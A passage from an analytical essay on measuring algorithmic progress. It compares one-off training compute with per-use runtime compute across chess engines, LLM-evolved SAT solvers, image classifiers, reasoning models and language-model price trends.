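For an engine that learns by playing itself, the number of training moves is a natural measure of one-off compute. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program on which Leela is based, learned from 44 million games. The human games in Ruoss and colleagues' dataset contain about 53 different positions each. If AlphaZero's training games were that long, they had 2.3 billion moves in total. In tests by Ruoss and colleagues, AlphaZero took 0.29 seconds per move on one of Google's TPU chips. If it spent as long on each move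 during training, the games alone would take 22 years on one chip. Users would have to play another 44 million games at the same speed before runtime compute matched the compute used for the training games. With a thousand times as much search per move, 44,000 games would be enough.

According to *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), a distributed group of contributors trains Leela continuously, so its total training compute is not fixed. A later Leela network can be stronger than an earlier one simply because it has learned from more games.

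Endgame tables are a different kind of one-off computation. A program works backwards from finished positions and stores the correct result for every position with up to a given number of pieces, so an engine can look up the result instead of searching for it. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke puts the size of the seven-piece tables at 140 terabytes and their value at about 50 Elo points. At 73 points per doubling, 50 points are worth 1.6 times as much thinking time, or 18 extra seconds in a 30-second game. Even if computing each byte took only a millionth of a second, building the tables would take one processor more than four years, and the extra seconds would add up to that much time only after nearly 8 million games. But the tables are exact and do not go out of date, so every later engine can share them, whereas a network loses its value when a better one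 replaces it. Hippke considers the effect of opening books small.

### Chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues used their dataset to train a transformer that plays without searching. For each legal move, it predicts the chance of winning that Stockfish would assign, and the program plays the move with the highest prediction. The largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on the chess site Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. The program does use Stockfish's search when the network gives each of its five best moves a winning chance above 99%. Stockfish then checks those predictions and chooses among the moves, because the network alone sometimes failed to finish games it was winning.

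The published settings allow an estimate of the compute. Training took 10 million steps with 4,096 examples each, and every example has 79 tokens. At 6 operations per parameter per token, that is

10⁷ × 4,096 × 79 × 6 × (2.7 × 10⁸) ≈ 5.2 × 10²¹ operations.

Playing one move means running the network about 30 times, once per legal move. At 2 operations per parameter per token, this takes 1.3 × 10¹² operations. Training therefore took as much computation as playing about 4 billion moves.

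The network takes 57 milliseconds per move, and the Stockfish set-up that labelled its data takes 1,525, a ratio of 27. This ratio is not a runtime speedup, because the network is weaker. It scored 2,299 points in a tournament among the programs, while Stockfish scored 2,711. The hardware also differs, since the network ran on a TPU. An ordinary processor core carries out perhaps 10 to 100 billion operations per second, so Stockfish uses something like 15 to 150 billion per move. The network uses at least eight times as many and finishes sooner only because the TPU does so many at once.

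Leela's network is a fairer comparison. Without search, it scored 2,292 in the same tournament, within the margin of error of the transformer's 2,299, and took 4.3 milliseconds per move on the same type of chip. That is a 13-fold runtime speedup at equal strength. Much of it probably comes from the design, since Leela's network rates all the moves in one pass. But Ruoss and colleagues could measure F for only one of the programs, though they could measure R for both, because the Leela project had not fully described how it trained this network when they ran their tests. Nobody can therefore calculate a break-even point from their results.

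Ruoss and colleagues wanted to know whether a network could absorb a search algorithm, while the Leela project aims to build the strongest possible player, as *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) points out. Leela's newer transformers play better than Ruoss and colleagues' network at a similar size and with fewer operations. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes one of them, BT4, as grandmaster-level without search, but BT4's only games against a person were five wins against a player rated just over 2,100, well below a grandmaster.

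### Tuned, learned and machine-written solvers

A solver has many settings, such as how often to restart the search, and a tuning program can choose them by trying combinations on sample instances. Suppose a factory solves a similar planning problem every day in 10 minutes, and a tuning program finds settings that halve the time after 1,000 trial runs of 10 minutes each. The tuning takes 10,000 minutes and saves 5 minutes a day, so it breaks even after 2,000 days, or five and a half years. If 100 factories with similar problems share the settings, the tuning breaks even after 20 days. A benchmark would show a speedup of 2 in both cases.

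A mixed-integer solver must repeatedly choose which variable to split on, and learned branching uses a trained model to make that choice. One careful method solves linear programs for each of several candidate variables, which gives good choices but takes a lot of time. Researchers can record these choices on sample instances and train a model to imitate them. The careful method's running time then becomes one-off compute. Each run still evaluates the model at every split, so R includes that computation.

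Recent work uses language models to write the solver's code. *AutoSAT* (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write new rules for a small SAT solver and reported results separately for 12 collections of instances. If rules that suit one collection do not help on the others, only that collection's instances count towards n. *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) applied the approach to a larger program.

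Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, went further and let language models rewrite entire solvers. Their system, SATLUTION, started from five entrants in the 2024 SAT Competition. In each cycle, one Claude model planned changes and another edited the code. The system then checked the new solver's answers for errors and timed it on the 400 instances of the 2024 competition, with a limit of 5,000 seconds each. After 70 cycles, they tested the results on the 2025 competition's instances, which the system had not used. The best new solver solved 347 of them, compared with 334 for that year's winner on the same machines.

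Each timing cycle occupied 800 processor nodes for roughly an hour, so 70 cycles come to about 56,000 node-hours. The solvers used less than that because each runs on a single thread. Running 400 instances takes at most 556 hours per cycle, or 39,000 hours (1.4 × 10⁸ seconds) over 70 cycles.

The number of instances needed to offset this computation depends on the time saved on each, which we can only guess from the published counts. The winner used the full 5,000 seconds on every instance it failed to solve. If the new solver finished 13 more in 2,500 seconds each, those alone would save an average of about 80 seconds per instance across a set of 400. The new solver was also faster on many others, so 100 seconds is a reasonable guess. At that rate, it would have to run on 1.4 million instances of similar difficulty to save as much time as the timing runs used. The real break-even point is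 higher, because the correctness checks and the two Claude models also used compute.

Yu and colleagues reduced the number of wasted cycles by giving the system written rules about how SAT solvers work and which changes to avoid. In an early trial without these rules, three quarters of the 20 cycles were wasted, with 7 failing and 8 producing much worse solvers. With the rules, about a third of the solver versions (24 of 70) crashed, gave invalid results or were significantly slower. The early trial was small, and the system may have improved in other ways, but the difference suggests that a few pages of expert advice can replace a good deal of one-off compute.

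### When many users share the cost

Stockfish and the leading solvers have so many users that the one-off compute per use is close to zero. If people ran SATLUTION's best solver a billion times, the 39,000 hours would add 0.14 seconds to each run. In the Stockfish example, the gain over a billion games was 31, compared with 32 when the network's compute is left out. Someone choosing between two finished programs can ignore one-off compute, because the developers have already spent it.

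Even here, n counts only the uses before a better version replaces the program, which can be far fewer than its popularity suggests. GPT-5 and its update GPT-5.1 were OpenAI's flagship for only about four months in 2025. Usage in those months was still high enough for the point to hold, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $4 billion running all its models in that time, more than eight times its 2024 spending on final training runs.

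The objection fails when the question is how much of a gain came from ideas and how much from compute. Suppose the Stockfish developers of 2013 had received the 2021 source code and training method but had to train on their own computers. If the resulting engine had been 8 times as efficient as Stockfish 3, instead of 32 times, two of the five doublings would have depended on the growth in one-off compute. The number of people using the engine doesn't change this. Christiano wanted to keep such learned knowledge out of his matches for this reason, and warned in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* that including it could greatly overstate the returns to human research.

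Whether earlier developers could have done the one-off computation depends on the system. Koch and colleagues found that a modern processor was about 20 times faster than a Pentium III from around 2001. The 24 years of Stockfish evaluations would therefore have taken about 490 years on one Pentium III, or half a year on a thousand of them, which a group of volunteers might have managed. Training Ruoss and colleagues' transformer would have taken a thousand such machines more than 160 years at a billion operations per second each, so no chess programmer in 2001 could have produced that network, even with complete instructions.

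Ruoss and colleagues' results also show that one-off compute can raise performance without a new idea. They trained models of 9 million and 270 million parameters on the same data, with the same method, for the same number of steps. The larger model took about 30 times as much training compute and scored 274 Elo points higher. It also takes four times as long per move, so not all of the gain comes from training. On a chart of chess software over time, those 274 points would still look like algorithmic progress.

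A gain cannot always be split between ideas and compute. A commenter on Christiano's post argued that the large recent gains in Go and chess came mainly from hardware that made neural networks practical, since the algorithms were old. Christiano replied that better network designs and training methods are also research, and that progress in them may resemble progress in search. Both can be right, because the contributions interact. In the example above, the new method gives a factor of 8 with the old training compute and 32 with the new. But Stockfish 3 has no network, so extra training compute alone would not have improved it. The ideas therefore get credit for three of the five doublings if they are added before the compute, and for all five if they are added after it.

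Language models raise a similar problem, because a compute-equivalent gain leaves out the experiments developers run to find better training methods. The cost of discovering a method is also spread over more than one company. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what worked can repeat the result for a fraction of the original cost. Companies behind the leaders should therefore spend a larger share of their compute on final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and data from three companies is not enough to settle the question.

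## Converting training savings into runtime savings

Lifetime compute depends on a training ratio and a runtime ratio, but most studies of language models report only the training ratio. One can sometimes infer the runtime ratio from the training ratio, depending on how the new method saves training compute.

With N parameters and D training tokens, training takes about 6ND operations and use about 2N per token, so only the first depends on the amount of data. Suppose a new method reaches the old performance with g_N times fewer parameters and g_D times fewer tokens. The compute-equivalent gain is

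G = g_N × g_D,

while the runtime saving per token is only g_N. The conversion exponent k is the power that links the two:

g_N = G^k, so k = ln g_N / ln G.

The table works this out for a 16-fold training saving.

| Where the saving comes from | Fewer parameters | Fewer tokens | Runtime saving | k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters only | 16× | 1× | 16× | 1 |
| Half from each | 4× | 4× | 4× | ½ |
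| Data only | 1× | 16× | 1× | 0 |

Dividing the training doubling time by k gives the runtime doubling time. If training efficiency doubles every 8 months, runtime efficiency doubles every 8 months when k is 1, doubles every 16 months when k is 0.5, and never doubles when k is 0.

For language models, one half is a natural guess for k. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) gives a rule of thumb that a single run of a model takes roughly the square root of its training compute. This is expected if developers increase parameters and data in proportion, because training compute (6ND) then grows with the square of the parameter count N. But the rule compares models of different sizes rather than old and new methods, so it gives k only if new methods keep the same ratio of data to parameters.

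k can also be greater than 1. Suppose a developer has trained a model with four times the ideal number of parameters for its training budget and a quarter of the ideal amount of data. If the exponents α and β in the scaling law are both one third, which is close to published fits, a well-balanced model reaches the same loss with 1.9 times less training compute and 5.5 times fewer parameters. That makes k about 2.7.

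The value of k also depends on how the developer uses the saving. The data-only case assumes that a developer who needs 16 times less data uses 16 times less. The developer could instead keep the old amount of data and shrink the model until the loss returns to its old level. With the same exponents, a well-balanced model can shrink 4.1-fold. Training and running the model then each take 4.1 times less compute, so k is 1 instead of 0 for the same invention.

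Ho and colleagues' fitted rates for parameters and data would give a k of only 0.06, but their split between the two is too uncertain to rely on. Image recognition offers a more direct test.

### Image classifiers

Hernandez and Brown measured both kinds of saving at AlexNet's level of accuracy. Training compute fell 44-fold in seven years, and the compute needed to classify an image fell 18-fold in five. The two periods differ, so one has to compare yearly rates. Training became 1.72 times cheaper a year and running 1.78 times cheaper, which gives

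k = (ln 18 / 5) / (ln 44 / 7) = 1.07.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* reports that, at the accuracy of ResNet-50, efficiency doubled every 17 months for training and every 13 months for running, so k, the ratio of these doubling times, is about 1.3. On this evidence, the compute needed to run image classifiers fell at least as fast as the compute needed to train them.

However, the 44-fold training saving and the 18-fold runtime saving come from different networks. Comparing the two savings within a single network gives a quite different result.

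| Network | Training saving over AlexNet | Runtime saving over AlexNet | k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GoogLeNet | 4.3× | 0.38× | −0.7 |
| MobileNet v1 | 11× | 1.35× | 0.1 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 21× | 5.5× | 0.6 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 25× | 5.5× | 0.5 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 44× | 2.0× | 0.2 |

Replacing AlexNet with EfficientNet-b0 would cut training compute by a factor of 44 but would only halve the compute needed to run the network on each image. Most of the training saving comes from making fewer passes through the data, which doesn't affect the compute needed to run the trained network.

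Hernandez and Brown attribute the 18-fold runtime saving to ShuffleNet but do not show the calculation. A saving of that size implies about 0.043 billion operations per image, less than a third of what the ShuffleNets in the table use, so the figure probably refers to a smaller version. A network can set the training record by learning quickly, because the count of training operations stops when it reaches the target, but to set the runtime record it only has to be small, however long it takes to train.

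If the small ShuffleNet needed the same 90 passes as AlexNet, it would also take 18 times less compute to train than AlexNet. That would be about 15% more training compute than the larger ShuffleNet v1 needed, but the small network takes less than a third as much compute to run.

This also suggests why k is near 1. ImageNet has a fixed number of images, so if researchers train every network for a similar number of passes, training compute is proportional to compute per image. A network with half the operations per image then takes half the compute to train. Stopping training early breaks this proportionality for a single network, but the best results on the two measures still improved at about the same pace.

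Developers of language models choose how much data to use, so there is no similar link between the compute used to train a model and the compute used to run it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimated how much training compute individual changes saved, partly from small experiments and partly from other studies. They did not measure runtime, so the values of k below are based on how each change works.

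| Change | Estimated training gain | Effect on running the model | k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From LSTMs, an older network design, to Transformers | 352× | Depends on the sizes of the two models | Unknown |
| Better balance between parameters and data | 3.7× | The model shrinks by more than training compute falls | Above 1 |
| Mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each token | 2× | Each token takes fewer operations | About 1 |
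| Better selection of training data | Up to 3× | None at the same model size | 0 |
| Better optimizer, the rule for adjusting parameters | Under 2× | None at the same model size | 0 |

The k of a series of changes is the average of their k values, weighted by the logarithms of their gains. Measured in logarithms, the switch to Transformers makes up 72% of the total gain that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues could account for, so the overall k depends mainly on the k of that switch, which is marked unknown. It could be about one half if developers gave both designs a similar amount of data per parameter. It could be lower for long texts, because a Transformer, unlike an LSTM, compares each token with all the earlier ones, and the 2N rule leaves out this computation. The near-equal rates for image classifiers are therefore weak evidence about language models.

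### Trading training compute for runtime compute

A developer can also use more training compute to make up for less runtime compute, or the reverse, without any improvement in methods. One saving is then greater than 1 and the other less than 1, so k is negative.

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how training compute trades off against runtime compute in Hex, a game in which two players place tokens on a diamond-shaped board and try to connect their own two sides. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. In training, each network searched a tree of 64 positions before choosing a move. Jones then had some of the 9×9 snapshots play with trees of 1 to 512 positions.

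For every tenfold increase in training compute, a network could play equally well with about 15 times less compute per game. A hundredfold increase would cut compute per game by a factor of about 225, provided there is that much search left to remove. Once the search tree contains only one position, further training cannot reduce compute per game unless the network shrinks.

Jones had expected training to be a poor substitute for search, because the same improvement seemed to need much less compute at runtime. His explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play over all the positions that might come up. A tenfold increase in training therefore adds far more compute than a tenfold increase in search on one move, so whether training more in order to search less saves compute overall still depends on the number of games.

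Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended the experiment, and found that the exchange rate between training and search changes with the level of play. For weak players, 10 times more training replaced about 40 times as much search, while for strong players it took 40 times more training to replace about 13 times as much. Close to perfect play the exchange disappears, because larger networks could not reach that level without some search. Jones's factor of 15 falls between these rates and should not be applied to other games, or even to Hex players of other strengths.

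Villalobos and Atkinson compared several such techniques. They counted an exchange as efficient as long as its marginal rate was better than 6 to 1, so that a further 1% saving in training or runtime compute adds less than about 6% to the other. The table gives the widest range over which each technique met that standard, converted from the orders of magnitude they reported.

| Technique | Range in training compute | Range in runtime compute |
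| --- | --- | --- |
| Train a smaller language model on more data | 16× | 5× |
| Search more or fewer positions in Hex | 40× | 40× |
| Prune an image network | about 10× | about 10× |
| Generate many answers, with expensive checking | 10× | 28× |
| Generate many answers, with cheap checking | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |

The last row applies to tasks such as writing a program that has to pass automatic tests or proving a statement in a formal language. A weak model can make a huge number of attempts at these tasks, and the computer can discard the failures using little compute. Villalobos and Atkinson think few economically important tasks are like this.

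Pruning uses extra training compute to reduce the compute needed for each use. The developer trains a network, removes the connections with the smallest weights, resets the rest to their starting values and trains the network again. If each round removes 20% of the remaining connections, about ten rounds leave a tenth of the network. Because each round trains a smaller network than the last, the process takes only 4.5 times the original training compute. The pruned network needs a tenth of the operations per use, but it runs ten times faster only if the hardware can skip the missing connections.

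Training a smaller language model on more data can save some runtime compute for a modest increase in training compute, but larger savings require far more. In Sardana and colleagues' example, a 2.2-fold runtime saving took only 29% more training compute. By Villalobos and Atkinson's figures, a fivefold saving takes 16 times the training compute, and a tenfold saving takes 100 times.

Developers can combine techniques, and Villalobos and Atkinson found that the savings multiplied in full in at least some cases. They think this is unusual, because two techniques often work by the same mechanism, and they put the practical limit at a factor of 100 to 1,000. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* also describes the tradeoff as working only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

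### Reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out many intermediate steps before it answers. It can match a model that had much more training, but it generates many more tokens for each question. This looks like progress on a chart of training compute, even though each answer may take more compute to produce.

MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. To score 70%, models in one band of training compute needed 111,300 tokens. Models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million, 14 times as many. MIRI describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of 25), but its token counts give about 1.2.

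Token counts also overstate the extra computation. If developers scale parameters and data in proportion, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about 3.2 times fewer parameters and uses about 3.2 times fewer operations per token. A smaller model that generates 14 times as many tokens would then use about 4.5 times as much runtime compute as the larger one. This correction is rough because MIRI groups models by training compute, and models in the same group can differ in size.

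Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* draws on Jones and on Villalobos and Atkinson for the general rule that 10 times more runtime compute often helps as much as 3 to 10 times more pretraining. MIRI's token counts fit within that range. But if the correction for model size is about right, runtime compute helped more on this test than the rule implies.

The tradeoff between training and runtime compute should be less favorable on questions that depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. Villalobos and Atkinson expect it to hold for most language tasks, except those that need specific facts or very particular skills. For example, a model that never learned a compound's boiling point cannot always work it out by generating more text.

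The extra runtime compute also recurs with every question, so a developer cannot spread it over many questions as it can the compute for a training run. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this makes reasoning a lasting economic burden. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the burden may not last, because the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly. Epoch AI's argument concerns costs in dollars, which do not convert easily into a software speedup.

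### The price of a fixed score

For language models, the nearest equivalent of a solver speedup is the change in what users pay to reach the same score on a test. That price is a product of four things:

price = tokens used × operations per token × cost per operation × markup.

Better software can reduce the number of tokens or the operations per token. It can also reduce the cost per operation by keeping the chips busier. But cheaper hardware also lowers that cost, and more competition lowers the markup.

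Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run whole benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens it used by the lowest price available at the time, which they found in archived web pages. Counting tokens matters because a reasoning model can be cheap per token but expensive per question. They then estimated how fast the cost of achieving a given score fell, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

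To isolate the effect of software, they looked separately at open-weight models, which any company can download and serve. Competition should keep markups on these models low, so a fall in price is more likely to reflect a fall in cost. Finally, they removed the effect of hardware, which gets about 30% cheaper a year for the same performance.

| Yearly fall in the cost of a given score | GPQA Diamond (science) | AIME (competition mathematics) |
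| --- | --- | --- |
| All models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Open-weight models, hardware removed | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |

The two tests give very different price trends but almost the same result after the adjustments, which is encouraging. The result is still fragile. The 90% interval for the GPQA figure of 3.2 runs from 1.5 to 6.8, and the adjusted figure drops to 0.85, meaning no progress, if all open-weight models are included instead of only the best value at each date. A solver study faces the same choice between following the fastest solver and the average one, and Koch and colleagues followed the fastest. By that precedent, the 3-fold figure is the better counterpart, but it does not describe the progress of a typical model.

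Gundlach and colleagues compare their estimate of 3-fold a year with Saad-Falcon and colleagues' study of energy use, which found a 3.1-fold gain with hardware held constant. But that gain covers 2023 to 2025, so it is about 1.8-fold a year, well below their estimate. Holding hardware constant is also closer to what solver developers do than dividing a price by an average hardware trend.

Although the price of an older level of performance fell quickly, the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose between 3- and 18-fold a year, because the record-setting models were larger or reasoned for longer.

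Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline. Zhu built a price index like those statistical agencies use for computers, rather than following the cheapest model at a chosen score. The index uses 21,024 list prices and a capability scale based on 64 benchmarks. Zhu regressed price on capability to measure how much the price per token changes from month to month for models of equal capability.

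Between January 2025 and July 2026, that price fell by about 40% a year (95% interval: 10% to 59%), halving every 16 months. The prices of individual models fell by only 7% a year, because companies rarely change a model's price after release and the gains come with new models. Half of the total change occurred in February and September 2025, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026.

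Part of the gap between the two studies arises because Zhu followed the whole market instead of only the cheapest models. But Zhu also tracked the lowest price among models above a fixed capability, and it fell 1.6-fold a year at one threshold and 2.3-fold at a higher one, still far short of 5- to 10-fold. Rising token use cannot explain the rest, because it slows the fall in Gundlach and colleagues' costs and is not part of Zhu's price per token. Some of the remaining gap probably arises because Gundlach and colleagues' data start nine months earlier and end before the flat stretch of 2026.

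The estimated decline also depends on the choice of tests. Zhu found signs that six of the benchmarks linking older and newer models may have leaked into training data. Leaving them out barely changed the models' ranking, but it cut the yearly decline from 59% to 32% in one version of the index. Solver developers do not have this problem, because a solver either finds the optimal solution or does not.

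The price per token is also a poor guide to the cost of finishing a task. Zhu tried to measure that cost too, but had token counts from only one point in time, July or August 2026. He has withdrawn a result reported in an earlier version of the paper because the data couldn't show a change in either direction. He cites a 2026 estimate by Emberson and Roodman that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, but notes that his data cover too few of the same models to test it.

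Neither study adjusts for extra training. If a company uses 16 times as much compute to train a model one-fifth the size, the price of a given score can fall fivefold without any new method. The same applies to training small models on the outputs of large ones, which Gundlach and colleagues explicitly count as algorithmic progress. Better programs accounted for almost all of the gain when Bixby compared versions of CPLEX on one machine, but an unknown share of the gain in a price series comes from one-off training compute that someone else has paid for.

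With that reservation, these figures give a rough estimate of k. Each value in the table is the logarithm of a yearly runtime gain divided by the logarithm of a yearly training gain. The table uses three estimates of the training gain: 2.7-fold from Ho and colleagues, 6-fold from the combined benchmark scale, and 10-fold, which Ho later gave as his best guess.

| Runtime gain per year | k if training gains 2.7-fold | k if 6-fold | k if 10-fold |
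| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.2-fold (open-weight prices, hardware removed) | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 1.8-fold (energy study) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The 2.7-fold rate covers 2012 to 2023, before either runtime series had properly begun, so the other two columns give a fairer comparison. In those columns, k is between 0.2 and 0.7, and even these values may be too high because small models get extra training. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that k is below 1 for recent language models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses the 3.2-fold price estimate as its main measure of runtime efficiency and pools it with three training estimates, which lowers the rate to 2.5-fold a year. Pooling them treats a training gain as a runtime gain of the same size, which is sound only if k is close to 1.

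## How the gain depends on problem size and compute scale

Converting a training gain into a runtime gain requires a figure for the training gain, but many improvements do not have a single one. Suppose an old algorithm takes n³ steps on a problem of size n and a new one takes 100n². The speedup is

n³ / 100n² = n / 100.

The new algorithm is 10 times as fast as the old one at a problem size of n = 1,000 and 10,000 times as fast at n = 1,000,000, but only half as fast at n = 50. If researchers took ten years to find the new algorithm, the doubling time for speed is three years at n = 1,000 and nine months at n = 1,000,000.

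The speedup is also ambiguous when the computing budget is fixed. With a billion steps, the old algorithm can handle problems up to n = 1,000 and the new one up to n = 3,162. The new algorithm is 10 times faster at the smaller size and 32 times faster at the larger. Christiano's two chess matches would show the same kind of difference. Measured by problem size instead of time, the gain is 3.2-fold.

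Faster hardware then raises the speedup even if neither algorithm changes. With a budget of B steps, the new algorithm can handle problems of size √B / 10, where the speedup is √B / 1,000, so each fourfold increase in computing power doubles the speedup. If computers double in speed every two years and users always solve the largest problem they can, the measured speedup doubles every four years.

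People often use faster computers to solve larger problems. Weather forecasters divide the atmosphere into blocks, and halving the width of a block takes about eight times as much computation. Thompson and colleagues report that the leading European forecasting centre shrank its blocks from 210 kilometres wide in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016. By that rule, the finer grid alone takes about 13,000 times as much computation.

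### Textbook algorithms

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson calculated speedups of this kind for a wide range of problems. They grouped the algorithms from 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers into 113 families, each solving one problem, such as sorting a list. They included only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer. A new algorithm counted as an improvement if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with the problem size n than before, for example as n log n instead of n². For 110 of the families, they could calculate an average yearly improvement since the first algorithm.

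| Problem size n | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median yearly improvement | Doubling time at the median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% | 12 years |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% | 5 years |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% | 2.8 years |

The paper's summary gives a range of 30 to 43% for "moderate-sized problems", which covers problem sizes from a million to a billion and is not a margin of error. The median family improves faster than hardware only when n exceeds about a trillion. In an earlier draft, *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, Sherry and Thompson found shares of 17, 30 and 45% among 125 rated families, so the pattern does not depend much on the exact list.

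Algorithm families varied widely around the medians. Nearly half improved little or not at all, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year because researchers replaced an algorithm whose steps grow exponentially with one whose steps grow as a power of the problem size n. Nearest-neighbour search finds the stored item most similar to a given one. No longer having to check every item makes it n / log₂ n times faster for n items, which is a speedup of about 15 with 100 items and about 4 million with 100 million.

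Algorithms also improve unevenly, which a yearly rate does not show. One family of algorithms finds the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. The first, from 1977, took n³ steps for a list of n numbers, and by 1982 Kadane had found one that takes n. The speedup is n², which is a million for a list of 1,000 numbers and a trillion for a list of a million. Averaged over 1977 to 2019, the speedup doubled about every two years for the short list and every year for the long one, but all of the progress took place in the first five years.

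These step counts are a poor guide to progress in solvers. Sherry and Thompson count no effective improvement when an algorithm goes from one exponential growth rate to another, because large problems still take too long to solve. All known methods for SAT and mixed-integer programming take exponential time in the worst case, so by this rule solvers for them have made no progress. Koch and colleagues nevertheless measured a 50-fold speedup on mixed-integer programs. The speedup was possible because developers exploit patterns in users' actual instances, which are rarely the worst case. Conversely, a linear programming algorithm with a much better worst case might save users no time, because the simplex method is already fast on most real problems, though it takes exponential time on specially built ones.

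The growth rate also leaves out constants, such as the 100 in 100n². The fastest known methods for multiplying matrices have such large constants that, as far as Sherry and Thompson know, nobody has implemented them. They reconstructed the constants for 65% of the families and found that including them made almost no difference. This may not hold for the other families because, as they acknowledge, an algorithm with a huge constant is often complicated, and its constant is hard to work out. They also exclude savings in memory, approximate answers and the use of parallel processors, so moving a linear-programming solver to a GPU would not count as an improvement.

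### Scaling exponents in machine learning

In machine learning, training compute can play the part of n. Suppose that a model's loss falls towards a floor E as training compute C grows:

L = E + A × C^(−a).

The exponent a sets how quickly extra compute reduces the loss. An old and a new method reach the same loss when

A_old × C_old^(−a_old) = A_new × C_new^(−a_new).

Solving for C_new and dividing C_old by it gives the compute-equivalent gain,

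G = K × C_old^(1 − a_old/a_new),

where K is a constant that depends on A_old, A_new and a_new. If the two exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain keeps growing with compute. The earlier example has the same form. The old algorithm's cost is C = n³ and the new one's is 100 × C^(2/3), so the speedup is C^(1/3) / 100.

Gundlach and colleagues measured these exponents for LSTMs and Transformers. They trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same collection of web text. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design, then fitted the formula to the best results at each level of compute. The exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers, so the gain grows as C_old^0.28. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute therefore multiplies the gain from switching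 to a Transformer by about 1.9.

| Reference point | Gain of modern Transformers over LSTMs |
| --- | --- |
| The loss a Transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ operations | 7.9 |
| A lower loss, which takes a Transformer about 3 × 10¹⁶ operations | 29 |
| Typical training compute in 2017, by extrapolation | about 77 |

The gain from most of the smaller changes to Transformers since 2017 depends little on compute scale. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer with four older components, and its scaling exponent was 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's 0.093. Multiplying the gains from replacing the components one at a time gave 3.55, but replacing all four together gave a gain of only 1.33. They suggest that an old component may work worse in a modern model than it did in an old one, so multiplying gains measured separately can exaggerate the total. For the whole change from LSTMs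 to modern Transformers, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical training budget for 2023, to compare them with the 22,000-fold gain implied by Ho and colleagues' fit. The total gain came to about 3,360-fold. The Transformer and a better balance between parameters and data account for all but a factor of about 2.6. At 10¹⁶ operations, they put the total at perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give in ten years. Even with generous allowances for better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens, that total stays below 100-fold.

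Unusually, the gain from balancing parameters and data better first falls with scale and then rises. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. The Chinchilla rule of 2022 divides it about equally between parameters and data. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the gain from switching to the Chinchilla rule, assuming the Chinchilla scaling law is correct. The formula gives the following values.

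| Training compute under the older rule | Gain from the Chinchilla rule |
| --- | --- |
| 10¹⁶ | 2.6 |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 |
| 10²² | 3.4 |
| 10²⁴ | 18 |

A developer who compared the two rules at 10¹⁹ operations would have seen no difference. It is also unclear how many developers followed the older rule, so the historical gain may have been smaller.

### One series of models, two rates of progress

Suppose a company trains a mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, with more compute each time and no other change. Gundlach and colleagues find that the gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, doubling every 17 months. The same models' gain over ordinary Transformers trained with the same compute stays at a factor of 2.

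The 63% follows roughly from the exponents. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. If the LSTM's compute grows at that rate, the gain is multiplied by 4.1^0.28 each year, a 48% increase. If the Transformer's compute grows at that rate instead, the exponent is 0.39 and the gain rises by 73% a year.

The zero is less certain, because Gundlach and colleagues took the constant factor of 2 for mixture of experts from earlier studies and did not measure it at different scales. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later estimates, 7-fold at 10²² operations and 20-fold at 10²⁰. The estimates differ in size, but in both studies the gain grows with compute. If so, progress relative to ordinary Transformers would not be zero. Other gains shrink with scale. In another study Forethought cites,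 filtering the training data helped small runs, but with enough compute it was best not to filter at all.

This matters for trends fitted to publication dates, because the training compute of leading models rose over the same years. If the gain grows as C^s, its growth over time has two parts:

growth of gain = growth at fixed compute + s × growth of compute,

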